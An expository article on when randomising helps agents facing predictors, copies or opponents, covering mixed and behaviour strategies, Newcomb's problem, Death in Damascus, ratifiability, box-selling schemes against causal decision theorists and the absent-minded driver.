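# Randomised choice by agents that predict one another

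## When randomising can make a difference

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Game theory studies the same question when the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. In both fields, an agent normally can't do strictly better by choosing at random than by taking its best option. This result depends on assumptions that tend to fail when someone else can foresee the choice, such as a predictor who has studied the agent, a copy of the agent, or another player trying to work out what the agent will do.

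### Strategies and equilibrium

An action, or act, is a single thing an agent can do, such as showing heads in a coin game. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation the agent may face. An example is "Show heads if the other player showed tails last time; otherwise toss the coin and show how it lands."

A pure strategy involves no randomness. An agent with a mixed strategy randomly picks one complete deterministic policy at the start and follows it, while an agent with a behaviour strategy randomises afresh at each decision point. Someone about to play a coin game twice could toss a coin once beforehand to choose between the plans "heads, heads" and "tails, tails", which is a mixed strategy, or toss before each round, which is a behaviour strategy. The two kinds of strategy are equivalent when there is only one decision to make and, by Kuhn's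 theorem, when the player never forgets anything.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) works through the usual small example, Matching Pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a dollar from the second if the sides match and pays the second a dollar if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

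### Four decision theories

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of how decision theories disagree about what an agent should treat as depending on its choice. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Nothing the agent does now changes the contents of the opaque box, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so a CDT agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent performs it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box yields $900,000 on average and taking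 both yields $101,000 (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). An EDT agent therefore takes one box, as it would with any predictor whose accuracy exceeds 50.05%. In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026), EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among cases in which the agent does a, while CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if something from outside set the act to a.

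Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best before it observes anything, and then follows it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. Someone who sees the million may as well take both boxes, and Neal notes that most defenders of CDT and of EDT agree. A UDT agent still takes only the large box, because that policy leads the predictor to put the million there.

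Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that gives the best result wherever anyone computes that function. Two working calculators give the same answer to a sum though neither affects the other, and according to FDT the same is true of an agent and an accurate model of that agent. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT disagrees with EDT when the link between a choice and an outcome is only statistical. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The simple form of EDT has the agent abstain, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. FDT agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke, because the lesion does not model anybody's decision.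 UDT and FDT are both forms of logical decision theory.

### Why a coin normally buys nothing

Suppose an agent takes act A with probability p and act B with probability 1 − p. Write E(A) and E(B) for the expected utilities of the two acts. The agent's expected utility is then

p × E(A) + (1 − p) × E(B).

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it never exceeds the larger of them. The act with the larger number therefore does at least as well as the mixture, and the same holds with any number of acts. The graph of expected utility against p is a straight line, so one end is best unless the line is flat, in which case every p is equally good. In Osborne's words, a strategy that gives positive probability to more than one act is "never the unique best response".

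The argument applies even to Matching Pennies. In equilibrium both players toss fair coins, but neither has a positive reason to, because a player whose opponent tosses a fair coin wins half the time whatever it does. Zollman (2020) adds, in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, that an agent that strictly preferred a mixture to one of the acts in it would be sorry to learn that the coin had chosen that act, and would want to toss again. It would be awkward for a theory of rational choice to endorse such a preference.

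### A predictor and two boxes

The proof treats E(A) and E(B) as numbers that stay put while p varies. A small example shows what happens when they move.

An agent may take one of two closed boxes, and a predictor has put a dollar in one of them. In a comment on cousin_it's post *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), Scott Garrabrant describes the deterministic version, in which the predictor simulates the agent and puts the dollar in the box that the agent will not pick. Any program without an outside source of randomness then gets nothing.

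Now suppose the agent takes the left box with probability p, and the predictor knows p but not the outcome of the draw. The predictor puts the dollar in the box that the agent is less likely to take. If p is below 1/2, the dollar is on the left and the agent finds it with probability p. If p is above 1/2, the dollar is on the right and the agent finds it with probability 1 − p. At p = 1/2, the predictor can use either box, and the agent finds the dollar half the time. The agent's average earnings are min(p, 1 − p) dollars, which is zero for either pure act and half a dollar at p = 1/2.

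The graph is a tent rather than a straight line because the value of taking the left box depends on p. Taking it is worth a dollar to an agent with p below 1/2 and nothing to one with p above 1/2, so there is no single value that the proof could use. If the dollar were instead in the left box with some probability q that did not depend on the agent's policy, the earnings would be pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). That is a straight line in p, so a pure act would do as well as any randomised policy.

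The amount of randomness also matters, because adding a little randomness to a predictable choice recovers only a little of the loss. For example, an agent that takes the left box 99% of the time earns one cent on average.

### Where the proof gives way

The two-box agent profits because its payoff depends on its policy as well as on the act it performs. A payoff can depend on policy in this way without an exotic predictor. Zollman imagines an acquaintance who offers someone two cookies of different sizes. The acquaintance thinks people who choose the large one are greedy and people who choose the small one are falsely modest, but approves of people who toss a coin to decide. Tossing the coin therefore secures the acquaintance's good opinion, which simply choosing either cookie would not.

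Economists meet the same structure in commitment games, where a leader announces a strategy and a follower responds to it. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives a clean case, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader commits to Up, the follower plays Left and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. But if the leader commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still the follower's better reply, and the leader gets 2.49 on average. Moving the odds closer to even brings this average arbitrarily close to 2.5. The follower must see the odds and not the result. A leader who tossed a coin to decide which pure commitment to announce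 could never average more than 2, because the follower would respond to the announcement.

In this example, the follower is indifferent at exactly even odds, and if it plays Left, the leader's average falls from 2.5 to 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that when the leader's payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is, with probability one, either pure or mixed and open to this kind of harm when the follower chooses among equally good replies. The two-box agent is safe at p = 1/2 because the payoffs there are a special case in which the predictor's indifference does not hurt the agent.

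Randomising helps only if the agent's average payoff is a nonlinear function of the probabilities it chooses. Neal mentions a variant of Newcomb's problem, due to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the payoff depends on the agent's policy but randomising still doesn't help. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p with which the agent will take one box, so the agent averages 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This function is linear and highest at p = 1, so even an agent who accounts for the predictor when choosing p does best by always taking one box.

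Expected payoff can also be nonlinear in the agent's probability when there are several copies of the agent, or when one agent has a poor memory. In another of his comments on cousin_it's post, Garrabrant puts two identical copies in identical rooms and asks each to say A or B. They win if their answers differ. Under a mixed strategy the copies share a single draw, so they give the same answer and always lose. Under a behaviour strategy each copy draws separately, and if each says A with probability p, they win with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. The formula multiplies p by 1 − p because two choosers apply one policy, whereas the proof assumed that the agent's own probability enters once. A driver who cannot remember which of two junctions he has reached likewise applies one policy at both. cousin_it models UDT as the search for the best behaviour strategy in a one-player game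 whose player may be unable to tell some decision points apart. Garrabrant objected that whether an agent can make independent draws at such points is an empirical question and should not be settled by assumption.

In other cases, no definite prediction can come true. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and a contrary chooser takes both boxes on seeing the million and only the large box on finding it empty. Neal points out that the predictor cannot be right about this person. If it predicts one box, it fills the large box and the chooser takes two; if it predicts two, it leaves the large box empty and the chooser takes one. Players who predict each other can face a similar problem, as they do in Matching Pennies. A prediction in the form of a probability may still be correct. Suppose the contrary chooser hears the predicted probability of taking one box, then takes two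 if it is above 1/2, takes one if it is below, and tosses a fair coin if it is exactly 1/2. Then 1/2 is the only correct prediction. The coin need not earn the chooser anything, but the proof compares pure acts against a settled state of the world, and these problems have such a state only if the chooser can randomise.

### Private, shared and pseudorandom choice

Whether randomising helps depends on who can see the result of the draw. A private coin is a source of chance that only one agent sees, so a predictor may know the odds the agent has chosen without knowing the result. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each move with probability 1/3. Learning these odds doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can foresee the output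 of the robot's random number generator wins every round. Against a predictor who can foresee the result, the two-box agent again earns nothing, whatever p it picks. The timing of the draw also matters. If the robot's owner draws rock in advance and then sends a robot that can only play rock, either kind of foresight reveals the move.

An agent can do worse by keeping its coin private. Kovařík and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who can entrust money to Bob's robot. If she does and the robot cooperates, each gains 20; if it cheats, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100; if she walks away, both get 0. For a fee of 2 she may examine the robot first. If the examination reveals what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than if she walks away. If it reveals only the odds, Bob does better by sending a robot that cooperates only five times in six, the lowest rate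 at which trusting it does not lose Alice money on average. She then cannot earn back her fee, so she does not examine the robot, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

Robert Nozick, who first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal thinks this is as unmotivated as a rule against using logarithms, but he shows that private coins do change the problem. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It guesses each group's likelier act and is right 80% of the time. Yet a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the million is there however the coin falls, because the act gives no further evidence about the box once the policy is known.

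A shared coin, whose result several agents or copies all see, doesn't help copies who need to act differently, for the same reason that a mixed strategy doesn't. It can help players who need to coordinate. Osborne analyses two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different concerts. Each gets 2 at their favourite, 1 at the other, and 0 if they go separately. In the equilibrium with private coins, they often end up at different concerts and average only 2/3 each. If they let one public toss decide for both, they average 3/2 each, and neither gains by disobeying it alone. This is called a correlated equilibrium. A predictor who also sees the toss can tell which concert they will attend.

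A pseudorandom choice is fixed by a computation, but a reasoner with limited resources cannot tell it from chance. Neal's example is a person who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number, without having worked out the sum. To that person, the method is as good as tossing a coin. A predictor who simulates the person's thoughts in enough detail will also do the sum, but the method may be enough against a weaker predictor. Two copies with the same phone number will reach the same answer, so between copies the method behaves like a shared coin. Zollman argues that being unpredictable to somebody else is what helps an agent in these problems, and that the agent's own uncertainty is a by-product. Poker players can use the deal to make themselves unpredictable, by bluffing on certain losing hands and not on others. Each player knows exactly what they will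 do with the hand they hold, while the opponent, who cannot see it, still faces the right odds of a bluff.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs in one of Osborne's versions, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

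Let one player cooperate with probability y and the other, independently, with probability x. The first player's average payoff is 2xy + 3x(1 − y) + (1 − x)(1 − y), which simplifies to 1 + 2x − y. This payoff falls by the amount y increases and rises by twice the amount x increases. For any fixed x, the first player therefore does best with y = 0. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

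Yudkowsky and Soares consider a player whose opponent is a psychological twin, certain to reason the same way and reach the same conclusion. A CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed and defects. An EDT or FDT agent compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. If the twins may also randomise, independently but with the same odds, then x = y and the payoff becomes 1 + y. This is also a straight line, so even against a twin the best policy is to cooperate for certain.

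## Predictors that foresee the choice but not the coin

A private coin helps an agent whose predictor knows the odds of the toss but not its result. A CDT agent may still see no reason to toss one, because it treats the prediction as already made, and tossing a coin against a fixed prediction never does better than choosing the better pure act. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this is a flaw in CDT, usually using a story in which the predictor is Death.

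### Death in Damascus

In the problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death is a very good predictor and has already chosen the city where he will wait. The man dies if they are in the same city and survives otherwise. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0.

Let d be the probability the man assigns to Death waiting in Damascus. Nothing he does now can change where Death is, so a CDT agent holds d fixed and values staying at 1 − d and leaving at d. If he decides to stay, Death has probably foreseen this, so d rises to nearly 1 and leaving looks far better. If he decides to leave, d falls to nearly 0 and staying looks better.

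Richard Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if, assuming the agent has chosen it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives the idea a causal form. Let U_A(B) be the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it had chosen A. A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as large as U_A(B) for every alternative B. If Death never errs, U_stay(stay) = 0 and U_stay(leave) = 1, so staying is not ratifiable, and neither is leaving, for the same reason.

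An EDT agent sees only two equally bad options. If staying also gave the man a chance to visit his mother, EDT would favour staying. A small bonus like this doesn't make staying ratifiable under CDT, because leaving would still look better to anyone who had decided to stay.

### Choosing a mixture

Harper answers that the man should choose a mixed act. He assumes that Death can foresee the man's mixture but not the result of the draw. Death then goes to the city the draw is more likely to pick, and the man's chance of survival follows the same tent-shaped graph as the earnings in the two-box game. It peaks at even odds, where he survives half the time wherever Death waits. The even mixture is also ratifiable. A man who is sure he will use it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so no alternative is worth more than 1/2 to him.

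Harper proposes that an agent first discard every unratifiable option and then choose whichever of the rest has the highest causal expected utility. If mixtures are not among the options, this rule can give very bad advice, as in a game devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A player picks one of three shells and keeps the money under it. If the predictor expects shell 1, he puts ten cents under it and nothing under the others. If he expects shell 2, he puts $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If he expects shell 3, he puts $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Taking shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, so the rule selects it. Once mixtures count as options, the player can also ratify taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. That mixture averages about $73 if the predictor's guesses follow the same odds and are independent of the draw.

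Harper also considers two partners who each expect the other to choose as they do. Each gets 10 if both choose the first option, 100 if their choices differ, and −1,000 if both choose the second. Reed Richter, who devised the case, thought it obvious that each should choose the first option and take the 10. But if each partner expects the other to randomise independently with the same probabilities, choosing the first option with probability 0.9244 is ratifiable and gives each an average of 16.8. This is more than 10 because the gains when their choices differ outweigh the rare losses when both choose the second option.

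The trouble with Harper's answer is that the mixture looks no better to the agent than the acts it mixes. In Damascus, a man who is sure he will toss the coin values staying, leaving and tossing at 1/2 each. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) calls such a mixture weakly self-ratifying, because an agent who is sure he will choose it values it as highly as the alternatives, but no higher. The equilibrium of Matching Pennies has the same feature, and Gibbard calls such equilibria neutral. The tie is more troubling against Death than in most games, because the man values tossing the coin and simply leaving for Aleppo equally, even though he has a 1/2 chance of surviving if he tosses and will almost certainly die if he simply leaves.

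Gibbard was replying to Edward McClennen, who thought the puzzle arose only in contests between rational players. Gibbard's counterexample has no opponent. In it, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke in just this situation. Someone who decides to smoke learns that smoking is probably dangerous for them, while someone who decides to abstain learns that it is probably safe. If the probability of having the gene rises continuously with the chance a person gives themselves of smoking, then at some intermediate chance smoking and abstaining look equally good. Gibbard concludes that the hard cases are those where an act gives evidence about something it cannot affect.

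He does not claim to know what to do in them, but he considers two possible responses. One is that no agent is ideally rational in such a problem, because a more powerful reasoner could always work out what the agent will do and act on it. He illustrates this with robots that play ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game with the structure of Matching Pennies. If each robot can read the other's deterministic program, they cannot both predict each other in time, because one would then match and the other would mismatch, and both cannot happen. The problem goes away if the robots choose truly at random, but not if they choose pseudorandomly.

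He also suggests that nobody needs to randomise. In a zero-sum game between Dick and Jane, the equilibrium requires only that Dick have the right probabilities for what Jane will do. Jane may be a person who always does A or a person who always does B, as long as Dick can't tell which. This works against an opponent who knows only that Jane is rational, but it wouldn't help against Death, who predicts what each individual will do.

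### Deliberation that ends in indecision

Another group of accounts describes an agent who thinks the problem through without ever making up its mind, unlike one who has decided to toss a coin. Skyrms modelled this process, and Joyce (2012) sets out the steps in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. At each stage the agent has a probability for each of its own acts. It calculates the acts' causal expected utilities from its current beliefs, then raises the probability of acts that are better than its current average prospects and lowers that of acts that are worse. The new probabilities change its beliefs about the world, so it calculates again, and it repeats this until nothing changes, at which point it has reached a deliberational equilibrium.

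In one version of the model, the agent updates each act's probability by multiplying it by the act's utility and dividing by the average utility. Suppose the man gives probability 0.6 to staying, and therefore also to Death being in Damascus. Staying then has utility 0.4 and leaving has utility 0.6, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. His new probability of staying is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.48 = 0.5. Both acts now have utility 0.5, so the process stops.

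The accounts differ on what the man should do next. According to Harper, his reasoning has made him a chance device. If he must act now, he will carry out the even mixture without needing a coin. Frank Arntzenius (2008) also required deliberation to end in equilibrium, on the principle that a rational agent should not foresee regretting its decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, takes Arntzenius to mean that the agent chooses to act at random. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, takes him to require only that the agent end up with certain credences about what it will do. On Schwarz's reading, the man should be exactly 50% confident that he will stay, and the theory doesn't specify which way he should walk.

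Joyce's account is the most permissive. Once the man has reached equilibrium, he may stay, leave, or toss a coin of any bias, since all of these have the same causal expected utility. If he can't find a reason to prefer one option, he may simply pick one. He will regret whatever he picks, because picking it will make him think Death is in the same place. Joyce denies that this counts against the choice, because the man does not know before choosing which of the two possible regrets would be justified, and his utilities already take both into account.

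Joyce developed this view in response to a case of Andy Egan's that many people think refutes CDT. A citizen can shoot at a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people much more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Using the 20% figure, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so a CDT agent apparently ought to shoot. Yet two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. Joyce compares acting on that first calculation to playing a blackjack hand without looking at one's own face-down card. Finding that shooting looks attractive is evidence of the lesion, so the citizen should keep thinking until the probability of having it reaches 25%, when both acts are worth 0. Shooting is then permissible, and Joyce accepts that it would remain so even if almost everyone who shot missed.

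All of these accounts need a value for being undecided, and Skyrms uses the average value of the acts the agent is undecided between. Plommer uses a bet to show how this average can mislead. Two brothers, Tom and Tim, are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. An even-odds bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But someone who must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog, is certain to lose, because the rule for choosing between the two fair bets is correlated with the result. A man in Damascus is in the same position if Death can foresee how his indecision will end, so remaining undecided is then worth 0 rather than 1/2.

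Schwarz argues that a CDT agent has no equilibrium in this situation. Neither city is ratifiable. An undecided man is sure to die, but since he has no idea which city Death is in, a firm decision for either city looks better to him. Schwarz then supposes that Death foresees the result of indecision every time but firm decisions only 60% of the time. The man surely ought to commit to some city, for a 40% chance of survival, even though neither commitment is ratifiable. Schwarz lists several possible replies for a defender of CDT, including that every act is forbidden or that CDT gives no verdict, but does not choose one.

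A commenter named Dmitri replied that an equilibrium always exists if the theory counts indecision as a further option with value 0. The agent gives that option probability 0 and each city probability 1/2. But this state is hard to distinguish from being undecided between the cities, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option. But he thought it could still be the solution to a problem, in which case its value must include any penalty for being undecided.

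### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) puts the coin up for sale. A merchant offers the man a fair toss, whose result Death cannot foresee, for a small fee c. The man must then go wherever the coin sends him. If d is again his probability that Death is in Damascus, a CDT agent calculates:

| Act | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1 − d |
| Go to Aleppo | d |
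| Buy the toss | 1/2 − c |

The first two values add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and buying the toss is not the best act for any d. Buying is not ratifiable either, because a man who is sure he will buy has no idea where Death is. He therefore sets d at 1/2 and calculates that going straight to either city would give him 1/2 and save the fee. Yet people who buy the toss survive about half the time and lose only a small fee, while people who go straight to a city almost always die.

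An EDT agent compares these records and buys. If Death foresees straight choices with accuracy a, choosing a city directly has an expected value of 1 − a, so the toss is worth buying whenever c is less than a − 1/2. At 99% accuracy, an EDT agent would give up nearly half the value of its life for the coin. An FDT agent also buys if Death predicts by modelling how the agent decides. Death's model would then produce the same "stay" or "leave" as the agent, and either choice would lead to a meeting, but the model cannot reproduce the result of the toss that follows "buy". Gibbard's gene, like the smoking lesion, would not give an FDT agent this reason to buy.

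Some defenders of CDT reply that the man does not need the merchant. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, works out that deliberation has one equilibrium, with probability 1/2 on each city and none on the toss. If indecision works as an unforeseeable internal coin, the man gets the same protection for free. Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, points out that the comparison between the theories therefore depends on what Death can foresee. With survival counted as 1, his tally of average results at first sight is as follows:

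| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the toss nor how indecision ends | 1/2 | 1/2 − c |
| Only the toss | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 1/2 − c |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two rows and EDT in one. But EDT does worse in those two rows only because Schwarz does not count the EDT agent as having a free internal coin. An EDT agent that knew its indecision was unforeseeable would have good reason to remain undecided.

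Ahmed had the third row in mind, and in that case Schwarz denies that a CDT agent should remain undecided. Death can foresee how indecision ends, so remaining undecided means certain death, and every alternative looks better. Being certain that one will buy the toss is unstable too, because going straight to Aleppo then looks slightly better. So no choice and no state of indecision is an equilibrium. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and he asks what we would think if the man had to give up his arms to toss the coin. If the man were confident that he would do so, he would also be confident that Death's location was independent of where the coin would send him. He would then see that he could walk to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz adds that if the theory must rank states that are not equilibria, deciding to randomise comes out best.

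Lu doubts that the story makes sense. If Death predicts from the man's past, he has no record of the man facing such a choice. If Death simulates the man's deliberation, the simulation ends at even odds and does not show which way the man will go. The second objection fails if the man has any fixed way of breaking ties, since a good enough simulation would include it.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a scar. Using it makes sense against a goalkeeper who reads the kicker's movements during the run-up. Lu thinks it is pointless against one who chose a side when the kicker walked onto the pitch and has since closed his eyes, and says Death is like this second goalkeeper. But if the second goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary kicks, kickers who use the gadget score about fifty times as often as those who don't.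 Lu concedes that CDT agents do badly if the problem is genuine and they cannot randomise for free, but blames their situation. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly argues that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

When every option is bad, it is easier to blame the situation, so Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a problem in which the agent can walk away without losing anything. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, they describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no coin that she cannot foresee.

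Whichever box the buyer takes, the probability that it contains the money is 0.25, so buying gains 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent assigns probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ to the seller having predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The CDT agent therefore expects to gain at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and it buys. Once it has bought a box, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

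Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers. A buyer avoids the fee if on Tuesday it follows the policy it would have chosen on Monday, but this does not protect it when there is only one decision.

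The scheme works even if the seller predicts only slightly better than chance. If she predicts the buyer's box with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other box, and the CDT agent will still buy while she profits on average. With 51% accuracy, that range is $2 to about $2.04. People who try to be unpredictable often fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

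A buyer who chooses between the boxes by tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee finds the $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. Under Harper's rule, the buyer must do this, because the even mixture is the only ratifiable option. Under ordinary CDT, the buyer may do it but never has to, for the reason Gibbard gave. A CDT agent that breaks ties alphabetically always takes the same box and keeps losing money. The coin therefore helps CDT agents only if their theory includes a ratifiability requirement or they happen to break ties at random.

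### Predictors that penalise randomising

The seller can respond to the coin by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no option is then ratifiable. A buyer sure of taking one box would prefer the other. A buyer sure of declining would expect both boxes to be full, and so would prefer to buy. A buyer sure of randomising would expect both to be empty, and so would prefer to decline. An ordinary CDT agent might avoid a loss to this seller by suspecting that the boxes are empty and declining. But if the seller instead watches for a coin toss and empties the boxes when she sees one, tossing the coin causes the loss, so the CDT agent won't toss it and will buy a box as before.

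Nozick's stipulation for Newcomb's problem, that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises, works like the first of these penalties. Suppose an agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and takes both boxes otherwise, using a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. Its average winnings depend on how the predictor responds to p:

| When the predictor fills the opaque box | p = 1 | p = 0.51 | p = 0 |
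|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever p is above 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,490 | $1,000 |
| With probability p (Aaronson) | $1,000,000 | $510,490 | $1,000 |
| Only when p = 1 (Nozick) | $1,000,000 | $490 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes in every row. An agent that accounts for how the prediction depends on p will want to randomise only in the first row. There it does best by setting p as little above 1/2 as possible. This gets it the million and, almost half the time, the extra $1,000, an opportunity that Nozick's rule removes.

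Whether the rule is fair depends on what a decision problem may reward. If a predictor may penalise the way an agent decides, any theory can be made to fail. Lu remarks that one can always imagine a demon that punishes people for deliberating as CDT recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other decision. They are right that a predictor could foresee such decisions and that an agent might have to deal with one that does. It is also not obvious that a predictor that responds to p is judging the way the agent decides, because p describes what the agent would do over many trials, and the agent can choose p just as it can choose an act.

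Nozick's rule goes further, because it treats p = 1 differently from every other value, however close. An agent that takes one box with probability 0.999999999 almost never finds the million, even though watching a thousand of its choices would not reliably distinguish it from a deterministic agent. The predictor must therefore know how the agent decides. Read strictly, the rule also leaves the box empty for any agent that has even the slightest chance of accidentally making the other choice.

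A predictor that learns about the agent by running it a few times cannot make such a sharp distinction. If it runs the agent twice, it sees two different choices with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 2% when p = 0.99 and approaches 0 as p approaches 1. The agent's prospects then change smoothly with its policy, so by a standard fixed-point theorem at least one policy is ratifiable.

For example, suppose the box seller runs the buyer twice, with fresh random draws each time. If both runs make the same choice, she fills each box they did not take. Otherwise, she leaves both boxes empty. Let the buyer decline with probability z and take each box with probability q = (1 − z)/2. A given box is full if both runs declined or both took the other box, which has probability z² + q². Buying is therefore worth 3(z² + q²) − 1 dollars on average, which is zero when z is about 0.53 and q is about 0.24.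 With these probabilities, the buyer has no reason to prefer any other policy and neither gains nor loses on average.

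## Updateless choice of a randomised policy

A CDT agent never expects tossing a coin to be better than the best of the acts the coin decides between. A UDT agent compares whole policies, including the probabilities in them, so in Damascus it has a positive reason to toss a coin, provided that Death cannot foresee the result. These probabilities are part of the policy the agent picks, whereas a softmax choice over whole policies would make the picking itself random.

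A UDT agent can have a reason to randomise even when nobody is predicting its choices. The standard example is the absent-minded driver problem.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

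If he plans to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. To get home he would have to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, but he cannot tell the junctions apart, so a pure strategy has him do the same thing at both. A mixed strategy would not get him home either, because he would toss a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", and his average would fall between 0 and 1.

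With a behaviour strategy he makes a fresh draw at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This curve has slope 4 − 6p, so it peaks at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. The driver then takes the disastrous exit on 3/9 of his trips, gets home on 2/9 and sleeps at the motel on 4/9.

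The same payoff can be written as 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², which shows how precisely he needs to choose p. A fair coin gives him 1.25, and any p between 1/3 and 1 beats the motel. But an almost deterministic choice gains him almost nothing, since p = 0.99 gives about 1.02.

An information set is a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in a one-player problem a behaviour strategy can beat every pure strategy only if the player may pass through the same information set twice, a result they credit to Isbell (1957). If the player can pass through each set at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at that set, so the player can move them to 0 or 1, one information set at a time, without losing anything. Ordinary forgetting, such as forgetting the first move while knowing that this is the second, therefore gives the player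 no reason to randomise.

In the post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai shows how UDT handles the problem. He writes the trip as a short program that calls the driver's decision function at each junction, with a separate random string as input each time. The function is deterministic. It calculates the average payoff over all possible pairs of strings and maximises it by returning "exit" for a third of the strings. If both junctions supplied the same string, the function would return the same answer at both, and the driver could never get more than 1.

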